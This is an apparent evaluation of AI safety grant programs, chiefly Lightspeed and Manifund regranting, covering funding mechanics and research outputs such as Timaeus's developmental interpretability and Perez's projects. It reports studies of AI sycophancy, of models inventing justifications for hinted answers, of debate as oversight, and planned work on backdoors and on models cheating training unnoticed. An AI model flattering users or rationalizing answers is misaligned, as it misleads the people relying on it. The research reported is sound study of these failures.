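*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many simpler components, to search large pretrained models for groups of components that form the expected shapes. The main difficulty was false positives. Several components can form a triangle because each responds to a different kind of context, even if their activity doesn't represent how likely different possibilities are. The study therefore tested whether position within the shape helped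 to predict the model's output, and whether changing the position changed that output. Only one group passed both tests.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) also applies the idea to large models and cites four papers that Shai coauthored. But *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which extends the theory to interacting agents, still relies on small transformers and artificial data. It describes the crucial next step as finding beliefs in networks where nobody knows the correct answer in advance. More than two years after the first paper, other researchers are using Shai's ideas, but nobody has yet shown that they help check a real model's safety.

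### Vivek Hebbar's theory of cognition

The label "Hebbar Cognition Theory" seems to refer to Vivek Hebbar, who worked on the theory of cognition with a small team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. Members of the team discussed their year there in a forum dialogue, *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). Kwa recalled that the team first studied the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities might suddenly extend to new areas while its good behavior does not. They ended up looking for basic insights into idealized reasoning about how to reach a goal.

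For example, another member, Jeremy Gillen, wanted a simple model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. His first version stored the agent's beliefs in a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The agent could replace one part of the network with a more detailed version, often without changing the part that defined its goal.

Then Peter Barnett, also on the team, noticed that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. To do that, it would have to predict its own future planning, which raised more problems. Working through them helped Gillen understand why earlier researchers had studied how an agent can reason about itself. But it led to no insights that were new to other people, and several problems remained unsolved.

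Kwa was underwhelmed by what the team had produced and thought they had lacked concrete problems and research experience. Gillen said the project had failed by the standard of solving any part of alignment, but that he had learned more during it than in any other period of his life. Barnett was also disappointed with the results, though he thought he had become much better at spotting flaws in alignment proposals.

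These verdicts mostly concern work that came before the Lightspeed grant, so they shouldn't count against it. In late September 2023, Hebbar wrote that he was still working on a direction he had started around the end of June, and was somewhat excited about it. Lightspeed's deadline was July 6, so this may well be the research he asked it to fund.

The public record shows little of what came next. Hebbar posted nothing on the forum between May 2023 and June 2024, when he published a post on the different senses in which two AIs can be "the same". That post might have grown out of the funded work, but the link is too weak to count it as an inferred output. He then posted ten times between April 2025 and March 2026, mostly about AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems even if they are working against their developers. Two posts from early 2026, on causation and decision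 theory, are closer to his earlier theoretical interests but came more than two years after the grant.

Hebbar could have done a good deal of research without publishing it, so a gap in his forum posts is especially weak evidence that he did little. At MIRI, the team needed approval from its mentor, Nate Soares, to share his ideas outside the project. Kwa said this discouraged them from sharing anything, because it was hard to tell which of their own ideas had grown out of Soares's. It is unknown whether Hebbar still felt bound by these rules during the grant.

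MATS now lists Hebbar as a member of technical staff at Redwood Research, which works on AI control. If the grant was his, it may have supported him between MIRI and that job. A funder might be pleased with that. But his current research is on a different subject, so it probably draws little on the project Lightspeed funded.

### James Payor and proof-based cooperation

"Payor Alignment Research" is a vaguer label, but it fits James Payor, who works on the mathematics of trust between AI systems and on software that computers can prove correct. On his website, Payor highlights one result, about two programs that can read each other's code and must each decide whether to cooperate.

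Earlier researchers had each of two programs cooperate if it could prove that the other would. Each program's choice depends on the other's, but they can still cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. Payor found this unsatisfying as an account of how anyone makes a choice. In his version, a program cooperates if it can prove that, if it cooperates, the other will too.

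Call the programs A and B. A's rule is to cooperate if it can prove "if A cooperates, B cooperates". B's rule is the same with the names swapped. One way to see that they will cooperate is as follows:

1. Suppose A cooperates. It must have found the proof its rule requires. Anyone can check that proof, so it is also provable that A cooperates.
2. If it is provable that A cooperates, it is provable that A cooperates if B does. This is what B's rule requires, so B cooperates.
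3. Steps 1 and 2 together prove that if A cooperates, B cooperates. This is what A's rule requires, so A cooperates, and by step 2 so does B.

The argument doesn't use Löb's theorem, but it assumes that both programs have enough time to find the proofs, which real programs might not. If B always defected, A could not prove that B would cooperate unless A's proof system were inconsistent, so A would defect too.

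Payor's website gives no date for this result and doesn't mention Lightspeed, so the result doesn't count as an output of the grant. His dated work is from 2025 and 2026, when he was mostly designing a new programming language. An ordinary language lets a programmer declare that a function takes a list and returns a list. Payor's would also let the programmer declare that the returned list contains the same items in sorted order, and the computer would check a proof of this. Languages such as Lean can already do this, but he finds them clumsy and wants one that makes better use of AI to write the proofs.

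The language is relevant to safety because it could let people use code from an AI without having to trust the AI, as long as they had correctly specified what the code should do. Payor doesn't present it as a full answer to the problem. The project is very broad, and he was still looking for collaborators in 2026. It could have grown out of research that Lightspeed paid for, but that is a guess, because the first dated work came more than a year after the grant.

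Payor's case suggests why some researchers want grants rather than jobs. He thinks companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) should stop, and he advises against working for them. He also criticizes much of the work done in the name of safety. A job at a leading AI company is therefore not a realistic alternative for him, though these companies employ many other people with his skills.

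### Jacques Thibodeau

The $88,000 for Thibodeau Alignment Research seems to have gone to Jacques Thibodeau, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as jacquesthibs. According to the profile there, Thibodeau is an independent researcher in London who mainly aims to speed up alignment research with language models and interpretability. In one comment, Thibodeau describes working with others to find out which kinds of safety research AI agents could accelerate most. They expected tasks with easily checked results to be good candidates and were starting to run experiments.

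An alignment grant might support this sort of research, but the profile doesn't connect it with Lightspeed or show when it began. The profile does suggest that Thibodeau stayed in the field. Judging the grant would require a dated list of publications or a report from the grantee.

### Orthogonal and the four individual grants

Lightspeed's largest recommendation was $713,000 for Orthogonal, an alignment group, which was more than the four individual grants combined. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table lists the purpose only as general support, paid through a charity called Ashgro.

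A general grant can pay for salaries, rent or a change of direction, so there is no single promised result to check. Assessing Orthogonal's grant would require its full list of publications, its accounts and some information about what its staff did later. The count of outputs therefore excludes Orthogonal, and the four individual cases don't show whether the larger grant achieved more.

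## How Manifund's regrantors spent their budgets

Manifund, like Lightspeed, gave most of its 2023 money to something other than research by individuals. Many of Manifund's grants went to individuals, but these were usually small.

Manifund sent $2.06M to 88 projects in 2023. About $2.01M went to 54 grants, and $45,000 went to 34 projects through impact certificates, which are shares in a charitable project that pay out if it later wins a prize. Technical AI safety received $1.57M across 27 projects, about three-quarters of the total, while AI governance received $112,000 across ten. Donors from outside the regranting program gave $95,000 toward the grants, so regrantors supplied about $1.92M.

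### One grant from recommendation to payment

The largest grant of 2023 was $400,000 for computing costs, about a fifth of the year's grant money. It went to Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher who was supervising four projects outside the company. The Manifund proposal, *4 different projects*, lists 11 people working on them full-time, eight from MATS and three from universities. One project tested whether training on human feedback teaches models to flatter their users. Another looked for ways to make a model's written reasoning reflect how it actually reaches an answer. Testing this is expensive because researchers have to insert mistakes into the reasoning and rerun the model many times to see whether its answer changes.

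Perez told Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the five regrantors with large budgets, that a lack of money for computing was holding up the projects. A couple of days later, Aschenbrenner recommended $200,000 and published his reasons. He thought highly of Perez and considered the research worthwhile, but noted that the MATS participants were probably junior, so much of the benefit might come from training them. He also gave a lot of weight to Perez's enthusiasm for the projects.

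The recommendation then went to Manifund for its usual eligibility check. More recent proposals, such as Slosser's *Do humans maintain independence in normative decision-making when using AI?*, list three conditions for funding: the recipient signs a grant agreement, the project reaches its minimum budget and Manifund approves it. If a project falls short, donors get their money back. Aschenbrenner was the only person who judged Perez's projects on the program's behalf, because none of these steps includes a second review of the research.

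After a grant is approved, the money goes into the recipient's Manifund account, and the recipient withdraws it. The public record of Perez's account lists a $200,000 donation and a withdrawal of the same amount. In October, Perez reported that two projects had led to conference submissions and that the remaining money would last about six weeks. Aschenbrenner gave his other $200,000 to Perez, who withdrew it along with $100 from another donation.

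Aschenbrenner therefore spent his whole budget on one project, but in two steps, and he saw some results before the second. It is debatable whether this counts as money for individuals. Most of the researchers had no university post, but the grant paid for their computing rather than their living costs, and FAR AI was supposed to administer it.

### Large and small budgets

The donor's five regrantors were well-known experts, whereas many of Manifund's eleven had little or no experience of making grants.

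| | Large budgets | Small budgets |
|---|---|---|
| **Regrantors** | 5 | 11 |
| **Maximum budget each** | About $400,000 | About $50,000 |
| **Money available to the group** | $1.4M | $400,000 |
| **Grants initiated** | 5 | 11 |
| **Grants supported** | 15 | 41 |
| **Manifund's rating of the program** | 7/10 | 8/10 |

The small group had less than a third as much money as the large group but supported almost three times as many grants. The large group had about $93,000 for each grant it supported, compared with about $10,000 for the small group.

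Gavriel Kleinwaks, a regrantor who specialized in biosecurity, had a small budget of $50,000 and gave $41,700 of it to one proposal on detecting and controlling disease. She heard about it from a fellow regrantor, Joel Becker, who couldn't fund it himself because he had a conflict of interest. The proposal was for the British government and had an October deadline, and she liked being able to cover the whole cost. The recipient, Saksena, withdrew the money in two parts.

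Manifund had hoped for more consistent effort from the five experts, who also participated less in discussions with other regrantors. It concluded that people like them are busy, and that $400,000 isn't enough to justify spending much time looking for projects. But several people with only $50,000 worked hard to find them, so competing commitments probably mattered more than budget size.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, was the exception among the five. He made nine grants, all in technical AI safety, and Manifund raised his budget to encourage him to continue. But he was cautious about funding independent researchers. In Manifund's *Agency and (Dis)Empowerment*, he explained that he looks for a mentor with a solid research record, because junior researchers rarely do well entirely on their own.

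That grant was $60,000 for two mathematics students to write a paper on what it means for an AI to take power away from people. Researchers at Google DeepMind had agreed to supervise them. Of the money, $30,000 was to support the students for six months, $10,000 was for trips to London and $20,000 was for tax. A personal grant may therefore fund much less research time than its total suggests.

### The rush at the end of the year

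Regrantors spent slowly at first, committing only about $70,000 to six larger grants by mid-July 2023. Manifund suspected that they were busy, that the public explanations took a long time to write, and that each was waiting for someone else to pay, even though regrantors could decide alone. Habryka had complained about the same "donor-chicken" problem. Manifund responded with an evening "grantathon" where regrantors could write up their grants together.

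Until the last couple of weeks of December, Manifund expected much of the money for the large budgets to go unspent. Then Hubinger, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Adam Gleave of FAR AI made a series of recommendations that added up to more than the remaining money. Manifund had to refuse two grants it would otherwise have approved, and it apologized to the applicants, who may have believed their funding was settled.

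The refusals were possible because the budgets were spending limits, not money set aside for each person. Five budgets of $400,000 total $2M, but the group had only $1.4M to spend. This works if some regrantors are inactive, and Manifund says it planned for that in the small group, where eleven budgets of $50,000 were backed by only $400,000. It fails when several people spend at once, which a shared deadline encourages.

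Manifund thought it unlikely that the best opportunities had all appeared in December. Regrantors could probably have funded the same projects sooner, or found slightly better ones. Marcus Abramovitch, who began with a small budget, put the last $16,650 into a study of how the public responds to different ways of presenting effective altruism, an amount based on what was left rather than on what the study needed. Abramovitch explained that it had been hard to spread the budget over several months without knowing whether more money would come.

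### Joel Becker's experience as a regrantor

Becker had a budget of about $50,000 and made eight grants totaling $51,000. The largest was $17,550 for ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. Only three, worth $10,450 together, clearly paid for research by individuals. The others included grants to an advocacy campaign, a policy organization and a website that tracks forecasts.

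Becker considered his best grant to be the $7,200 he gave Robert Long, a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. In *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, Long asked for five weeks' salary so that he could spend less time on interviews and job applications. Becker estimated that these took 20 hours a week, or 100 hours over the five weeks. He raised this to 120 to cover expenses and in case his estimate was too low, and paid $60 an hour. He thought Long could manage without the money, and admitted that the subject was well outside his own expertise.

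Becker knew about Long's plans because they had briefly been housemates, which he disclosed as a conflict of interest. Regrantors often get their special knowledge of people through friendship or work, and these relationships make it harder for them to be impartial. Hubinger, for example, had mentored the founder of Timaeus before giving it $100,000, and Gleave had mentored a researcher to whom he gave $10,500.

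Only one of Becker's grants came from asking his contacts for recommendations, though he had expected his large professional network to help him find more opportunities like Long's. He suspected that he had met too few people in person that year, and that nobody would bring him an idea for a new organization when he had only $50,000 to spend. He could easily have spent more than $400,000 in five months on projects he thought worthwhile. But he felt that the value of his grants fell sharply after about the first $10,000, because beyond that point a donor was relying on his taste rather than on anything he alone knew.

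He thought harder about his grants than about his own donations because he felt responsible for whether a project went ahead, didn't want to look foolish in front of his colleagues, and had to choose among projects that nobody had yet endorsed. As a result, he planned to stop making recurring donations to charities. A committee member casting one of several private votes would feel less of this pressure.

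He was the first donor to nearly all of his projects, and most of them later received significant funding from others. He took this as some evidence that his judgment was good, but other regrantors had deferred to his reasoning in public comments on four of the projects, so their support was not an independent check. Similarly, Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* (2026) says that two other regrantors gave money to Timaeus because of Hubinger's grant and endorsement. Manifund presents this as a benefit of having a community of regrantors, and it does help a good project raise money quickly, but it also means that several names on a grant may reflect only one person's assessment.

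Becker tried to help the wider funding system. He made small grants to signal interest, so that other donors would stop waiting. He also left some promising projects to grantmakers who knew the subject better, and they funded all of them. He estimated that the work required about 59 hours, or around seven per grant, though he spent more because he enjoyed it. Unlike Lightspeed's evaluators, Manifund's regrantors were unpaid. This made regranting cheap to run, but it gave Manifund little power to insist that a busy expert do the work.

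### How much reached individuals in 2023

Manifund didn't publish the share of its grants that went to individuals, so any estimate has to rely on the grants with known recipients. Becker calculated that three organizations received more than 30% of Manifund's money: MATS, the Long-Term Future Fund and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behavior. He saw this as a bad sign because he doubted that regranting particularly benefited them. The three organizations received at least $600,000, Perez's projects $400,000 and Timaeus $143,000, which leaves at most about $865,000 for the other 49 grants.

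Some of that money also went to ChinaTalk, the policy organization, the biosecurity proposal, the study Abramovitch helped fund and a company that makes bacteria to prevent cavities. Excluding these lowers the upper limit to about $730,000, or 36% of the grant money. The real figure is probably lower still, since many of the remaining recipients are unknown.

At the low end, about $170,000 clearly went to AI safety research by one or two people. Besides the two mathematics students, the largest recipient was Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher, who received $25,000 from Abramovitch and $25,000 from an outside donor. Individuals doing AI safety research therefore received between about 9% and 36% of the grant money. Lightspeed's share, 27%, falls within this range, so it is unclear whether regranting directed a larger share of its money to them.

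### The program after 2023

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants worth $5.1M by July 2026, from 22 regrantors to 201 projects. It treats each contribution as a separate grant, so five regrantors who fund one organization count as at least five grants. This makes its count not comparable with the 54 grants of 2023. By late November, the total had reached $5.64M.

| Period | Money from regrantors | Basis for the figure |
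|---|---|---|
| **2023** | About $1.9M | Reported grants minus outside donations |
| **January 2024 to March 2025** | About $1.2M | What remains of the July 2026 total |
| **April 2025 to June 2026** | $2.0M | Reported by Manifund |
| **July to late November 2026** | About $0.5M | Growth in the reported total |

Regrantors supplied more than 90% of the money Manifund sent to projects in 2023, but their share has since fallen. By November 2026, Manifund had sent $18M to projects since its founding, 31% of it through regrantors.

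For its 2025 cycle, Manifund gave regrantors starting budgets of at least $100,000. In choosing them, it looked partly for people who could spend at least five hours a month talking to applicants and writing up grants. It advised them to make "local, small & fast" grants, meaning grants to people they knew who had little other funding and needed money soon.

The new approach seems to have been better at preventing a rush of spending at the end of the cycle than at getting every regrantor to make grants. Three of the first ten regrantors that Manifund announced for the cycle have no grants in its list, although they may have withdrawn. Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, made 38 grants, averaging less than $6,000. The last three months of the 15-month cycle account for about 13% of the spending, and regrantors gave only about $42,000 in the final month.

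For 2026, Manifund proposed starting budgets of $100,000, with more money for regrantors who make exciting grants. If it could raise $5M, it would give $200,000 each to 15 people with a good record and $50,000 each to 20 others. The remaining $1M would be a reserve, which would make refusals like those of 2023 less likely and let Manifund reward regrantors who, like Hubinger, turn out to be active.

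### Where the regrantors came from and where they went

Several early grantees later became regrantors. Perez, whose projects received $400,000 in 2023, gave away $150,000 in 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, joined for the 2025 cycle, as did Lisa Thiergart and Tamay Besiroglu, who had both worked at organizations with Manifund grants. Successful grantees are likely to know the field well, but choosing regrantors this way keeps decisions among a fairly small group of people.

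Manifund allows some conflicts of interest if regrantors disclose them. In 2025, Abramovitch gave $20,000 to CaML, a project to make AI systems care about animals. Abramovitch was on CaML's board and had helped write its funding proposal. In 2023, regrantors could give to their own projects, subject to extra scrutiny. By March 2025, Manifund had made its rules somewhat stricter and generally didn't let regrantors fund their own salaries, though they could still fund projects they advised.

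Other regrantors moved to new jobs. Becker joined METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and coauthored some of its best-known work. Manifund cites his career as evidence that regranting helps people develop. He saw the role as a way to build skills, but a few months of part-time work is unlikely to explain much of what he did afterward. By June 2025, Manifund listed Aschenbrenner as an investor at Situational Awareness. Hubinger, Gleave and Hendrycks were still in AI safety, where they had worked before Manifund gave them budgets.

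### Whether the program moved away from individuals

The largest sums in the 2025 cycle went to organizations. Forethought, which studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had asked Forethought to apply, gave $200,000 of that. Lyptus Research, a new safety group in Sydney, received $150,000, all from Becker. Lightcone Infrastructure, which had run Lightspeed Grants, received $135,000.

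About half of the 146 grants were for $5,000 or less, including $600 to present a poster in Tokyo and $502 for a researcher's trip from China to a conference. The ten grants of at least $50,000 accounted for 43% of the money.

Judging by the grants' titles, roughly $375,000, or 19%, appears to have gone to AI safety research, career changes or travel by one person or a few people without an organization. That covers 33 of the cycle's 88 projects. Including a team that studies how AI systems might cooperate without communicating raises the share to 23%. Counting only grants whose titles clearly refer to a particular person's work, career or travel lowers it to about 6%.

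These figures don't show that regrantors moved away from individuals, because the range for 2023 was 9% to 36%. The share that went to the three largest organizations is a firmer comparison, at more than 30% in 2023 and 33% in the 2025 cycle. Individuals received a minority of the money in both periods. The kind of work regrantors supported changed more. Most of the largest grants in 2023 were for technical research or training, whereas those in the 2025 cycle also paid for strategy research, a feature film about AI and a blogging fellowship.

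Hobbhahn had wanted to fund individuals who study scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers. In December 2025, he gave $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, to Lightcone, and acknowledged that this wasn't what he had meant the money for. Becker, by contrast, increased the share of his spending that went to individuals' research and careers from 20% in 2023 to about 37% in the 2025 cycle, judging by grant titles.

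There is still a strong practical case for using regranting to fund individuals. Many wealthy donors keep their charitable money in donor-advised funds, which mostly give to registered charities. To receive money from one, an independent researcher would have to find a charity willing to take responsibility for the grant. Manifund takes on that responsibility and handles the agreements and payments. In 2026 it began offering this service to people who want to regrant at least $50,000 of their own money, which it says could fund travel, career changes or independent research, for example.

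## What came of Manifund's grants

In 2023, Manifund's regrantors made three research grants that led to published work. They went to Jesse Hoogland's team, now Timaeus, to projects that Ethan Perez was supervising, and to the independent researcher Joseph Bloom. Including outside donations, the three projects received about $595,000, nearly 30% of Manifund's grant money that year. None of the recipients kept entirely to their original plans, and Bloom did his most widely used work after dropping the project he had raised the money for. Manifund highlighted all three grants in its review of 2023, so they probably aren't typical.

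### Timaeus and developmental interpretability

Hoogland's team asked for six months' funding to find out whether developmental interpretability was worth pursuing. Most interpretability researchers study a network after training. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) proposed watching its structure form during training instead. The team argued in its Manifund application that phase transitions, in which a network abruptly changes how it works, probably dominate training. If each piece of structure appears in its own transition, researchers can study the pieces one at a time, which should be easier than taking apart the finished network.

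The idea rests on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings produce the same behavior. Neural networks are like this. For example, swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the network's weights but not its output. The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which measures how precise the weights have to be for the network to work. Take all the settings near a solution whose loss (error) exceeds the solution's by less than a small amount, ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of that region shrinks roughly as

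V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and its loss is w². To keep the loss below 0.0001, w has to stay between −0.01 and 0.01. If the loss were w⁴, w could range from −0.1 to 0.1, ten times as far. The learning coefficient is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A lower coefficient means that more of the nearby settings work about equally well. Under the theory, such a solution is simpler.

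The theory also predicts when a learner will give up a simple solution for a more accurate one. A Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting by how well it explains the data, favors the solution with the lowest free energy, approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a learning coefficient 10 lower. After 1,000 examples, its extra loss adds 10 to its free energy and its simplicity subtracts about 69, so the learner prefers it. After 100,000 examples, the extra loss adds 1,000 and the simplicity subtracts only about 115, so the learner prefers the more accurate solution. The switch comes at about 9,100 examples. Engineers don't train networks this way, though. They use gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to one setting, so it was an open question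 how well the theory would describe real training.

In its next funding request, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus credited Manifund with supporting the first phase of its work and described what it had learned. The team and its collaborators had estimated learning coefficients in networks with up to hundreds of millions of parameters. They found phase transitions in very small networks, but larger ones changed less sharply, in stages. During some stages, the learning coefficient fell substantially while the loss barely changed, so the loss alone would not have shown that the networks were reorganizing.

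These results support the research program but not all of its original argument. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a 2025 review of Manifund's grants, Richardson thought the team had confirmed its key idea about phase transitions. Timaeus gives a more qualified account, because the sharp transitions it had expected to dominate training did not carry over to larger models.

One experiment used a language model with 3 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The researchers measured a separate coefficient for each attention head by varying only that head's weights. They could also limit the test to one kind of text, such as computer code. The coefficients tracked how the heads grew more different from each other during training. Some induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text, specialized partly in code. In an interview with Filan (2024,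 *38.2*), Hoogland discussed how the team had used the same measurements to find a new circuit, a group of components that work together.

Another experiment tested the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. The researchers trained transformers to infer a linear relationship from examples in the prompt and apply it to a new case. A network can do this with ridge regression, which works for many relationships, or it can learn a solution specific to the relationships in its training data. Timaeus found that ridge regression was simpler but less accurate on that data. During training, some networks moved away from ridge regression toward the more complex, more accurate solution. This shift fits the free energy formula, though earlier researchers had thought it conflicted with Bayesian theory.

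The team has had more trouble applying its methods to safety problems. In 2024 it asked for $670,000 for four such projects and received $80,680, about 12%. Hoogland's closing report, from August 2026, shows that Timaeus finished none of them as planned:

- **Evaluations based on a model's internals:** The team tried to distinguish models that had memorized a test from those that had learned the underlying skill. It didn't publish this work, though some of the ideas went into a later paper.
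- **Backdoor detection:** Timaeus didn't build its planned detector for backdoors, hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers. Someone else completed a similar project successfully, using a closely related measure.
- **Simplicity and deception:** The conceptual work became a position paper, and the applied work continued in a paper at the ICML conference in 2026.
- **Jailbreaks with many examples:** The team didn't do this project, but it studied related questions.

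Hoogland attributed the changes to the shortage of money and to new priorities that emerged during the research. Timaeus did solve one technical problem, and by about the end of 2024 it could estimate learning coefficients for models with billions of parameters.

Other researchers have found the approach interesting but are not sure it will work. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, called it one of the most interesting research programs in the field. Adam Gleave, who was informally advising Timaeus, praised its team and pace in 2024. He had not studied the work in depth, but he was skeptical of this kind of theory because other elegant approximations of neural networks had explained little. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 people work on the subject full-time. The hope in the original proposal was that it would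 become one of the main branches of technical alignment research within a few years.

Timaeus's researchers gained far more resources in June 2026, when they joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to launch Resolution. The new organization is looking for theoretical reasons to expect that an AI's good behavior in testing will continue elsewhere. It doesn't expect singular learning theory to provide these on its own. The theory might show researchers when to intervene in training, but not what behavior to aim for, so Resolution is also working on scalable oversight. It says all of its approaches could fail.

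Resolution's $160M grant from Coefficient Giving is therefore better evidence of confidence in the team than of the theory's value for safety. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it the funder's largest grant for technical AI safety. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108M is unconditional and the other $52M depends on hiring and computing needs.

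The condition affects Manifund's calculation that its stake in Timaeus would have grown 53-fold. *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) credits Timaeus with 20% of the full $160M and compares that with the $599,700 Timaeus had raised in 2023. Using only the $108M reduces the growth to 36-fold and the value of Manifund's stake from $7.6M to about $5.2M. The lower value is about the same as all of Manifund's regranting money up to then, while the higher one is comfortably more. The 20% is also a guess, though Manifund meant it to be conservative.

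### Computing for Ethan Perez's projects

Four papers seem to have come out of Aschenbrenner's $400,000 grant for computing, but only one clearly names Manifund. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to do what a sentence described. They took the reward from a model that scores how well images match text, so they didn't have to program one by hand. The acknowledgments list Manifund along with Open Philanthropy and several scientific funders.

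That project wasn't among the four in Perez's proposal. Three other papers fit the proposal better. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied models that flatter their users. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested whether arguments between AI models help a judge find the truth. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) presents a way to make models' written reasoning more reliable.

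| Paper | In the proposal? | Evidence that the grant supported it |
|---|---|---|
| **Rocamonde and colleagues** | No | The authors thank Manifund |
| **Sharma and colleagues** | Yes | Perez, a coauthor, credits the grant in a progress report |
| **Khan and colleagues** | Yes | The authors thank FAR AI, which was supposed to administer the grant |
| ***Bias-Augmented Consistency Training*** | Yes | It matches the project on written reasoning, for which Perez expected a paper |

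In their sycophancy paper, Sharma and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for computing funds and don't mention Manifund. But in an October 2023 update on Manifund, Perez wrote that the first $200,000 had helped to finish both that paper and the one on the robot. The link to the debate paper is weaker, because FAR AI also had its own funding. The proposal's fourth project, on models that learn to cheat their training without getting caught, has no established output.

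The sycophancy project had already found striking examples of flattery before the grant, so the money helped to complete it. Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2 was up to 27% less accurate when the user suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively.

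The researchers then looked for a cause in the human judgments that companies use to train assistants. They analyzed 15,000 pairs of responses and found that agreeing with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. People also preferred truthful responses, other things being equal. The preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, which predicts the responses people will like, scored a persuasive, flattering response above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections higher than flattery when they explained why the user was wrong, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored flattery higher 45% of the time.

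Human feedback therefore seems to be only part of the problem. Some sycophancy was present before the training stage that used the preference model. Selecting responses with that model even reduced some kinds of sycophancy, though by less than selecting them with a version of the model instructed to value the truth.

The paper on written reasoning addresses a related failure, in which a hint in the prompt changes a model's answer and the model invents a justification for it. The researchers trained a model to respond to a prompt with such a hint the way it would if the hint weren't there. They tested nine kinds of bias and found that training against one also reduced the other eight. The method doesn't require anyone to know the correct answers, so it might help on questions whose answers people can't check. But it needs a version of the prompt without the bias, which isn't always possible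 because, for example, a list of options always has an order.

#### The debate experiment

The debate project tested a possible way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Khan and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories that were typically around 7,000 tokens long. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of an AI model read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. They could quote from the story, and software marked the genuine quotations. Then a judge who had not read the story chose between the two answers.

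For comparison, the researchers tried "consultancy", in which a judge questioned a single AI adviser. The adviser argued for the correct answer half the time and the wrong one half the time, and the judge didn't know which. The table shows how often judges chose correctly.

| | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| **Question and answers only** | 60% | 48% |
| **One adviser** | 78% | 54% |
| **Debate** | 88% | 76% |
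| **Access to the story** | 89% | 92.5% |

For AI judges, debate closed about three-fifths of the accuracy gap between having no help and reading the story. People judging debates did almost as well as readers in an earlier study, who scored 89%, though readers would probably score slightly higher on these questions. The human results come from 953 judgments in the final test. When judges couldn't intervene in a debate, they were at least 75% confident on about two-thirds of the questions and were right on 94% of those. Letting judges question the debaters didn't improve the judges' accuracy.

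The most important result for AI safety is that making the models more persuasive improved judges' accuracy when models debated, but reduced it when a single model advised the judge. The researchers made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and having another model pick the most convincing. Debate improved accuracy because persuasiveness helped the side with the correct answer more, while a lone adviser reduced it because persuasiveness helped most when the adviser was wrong. If this pattern holds more generally, debate could become more useful as AI improves, while relying on a single AI's advice becomes riskier.

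The result may not hold in other settings. The debaters' only advantage was having read the story, whereas future systems may also reason better than their judges. The models' training had encouraged honesty, so debate might work less well with deceptive models. Most importantly, judges could rely on the genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right.

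Perez had wanted to get beyond that limitation. According to his proposal, his earlier research had already shown that debate helps when AI models quote a trusted document, and the open question was whether it would help when they wrote arguments freely. The debaters in the new experiment did write their own arguments, but they still had a trusted document to quote. Perez had also planned to test whether debates help people check step-by-step reasoning, such as solutions to math problems, but the paper covers only reading comprehension. Even so, the results were encouraging for a method with a mixed record. Quanta Magazine describes a 2022 study in which AI-generated arguments did not help people answer difficult questions.

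### Joseph Bloom's change of direction

Bloom raised $51,400 on Manifund. Abramovitch and an outside donor, Dylan Mavrides, gave nearly all of it in equal amounts. Bloom was already helping maintain TransformerLens, a popular software package for interpretability research. He planned to study trajectory models, networks that learn to act by predicting sequences of observations and actions. These are simpler than large language models, and he hoped that studying them would show how a network represents its goals.

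For the first few months, Bloom and a collaborator, Jay Bailey, worked on a model that plays a simple game on a grid. Several attempts to find circuits failed. In October 2023, they published a post showing that they could identify and change some of the model's internal representations of the game. Bloom then worked with Matthew Watkins on how the language model GPT-J represents spelling. Language models receive text as tokens rather than letters, but they still learn which letters many words contain. Bloom and Watkins found where GPT-J stored this information, and when they tried deleting letters from it, the model tended to name letters from later in the same word. Finding where a model stores a concept therefore doesn't guarantee that a researcher can predict the effect of changing it.

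Bloom wrote in a progress report on Manifund that this work had gone more slowly than he expected, that neither post had been especially popular, and that he didn't feel he could claim to have advanced the field much. He had bet that language models would be harder to interpret than they turned out to be. Other researchers suggested that he might need to change direction.

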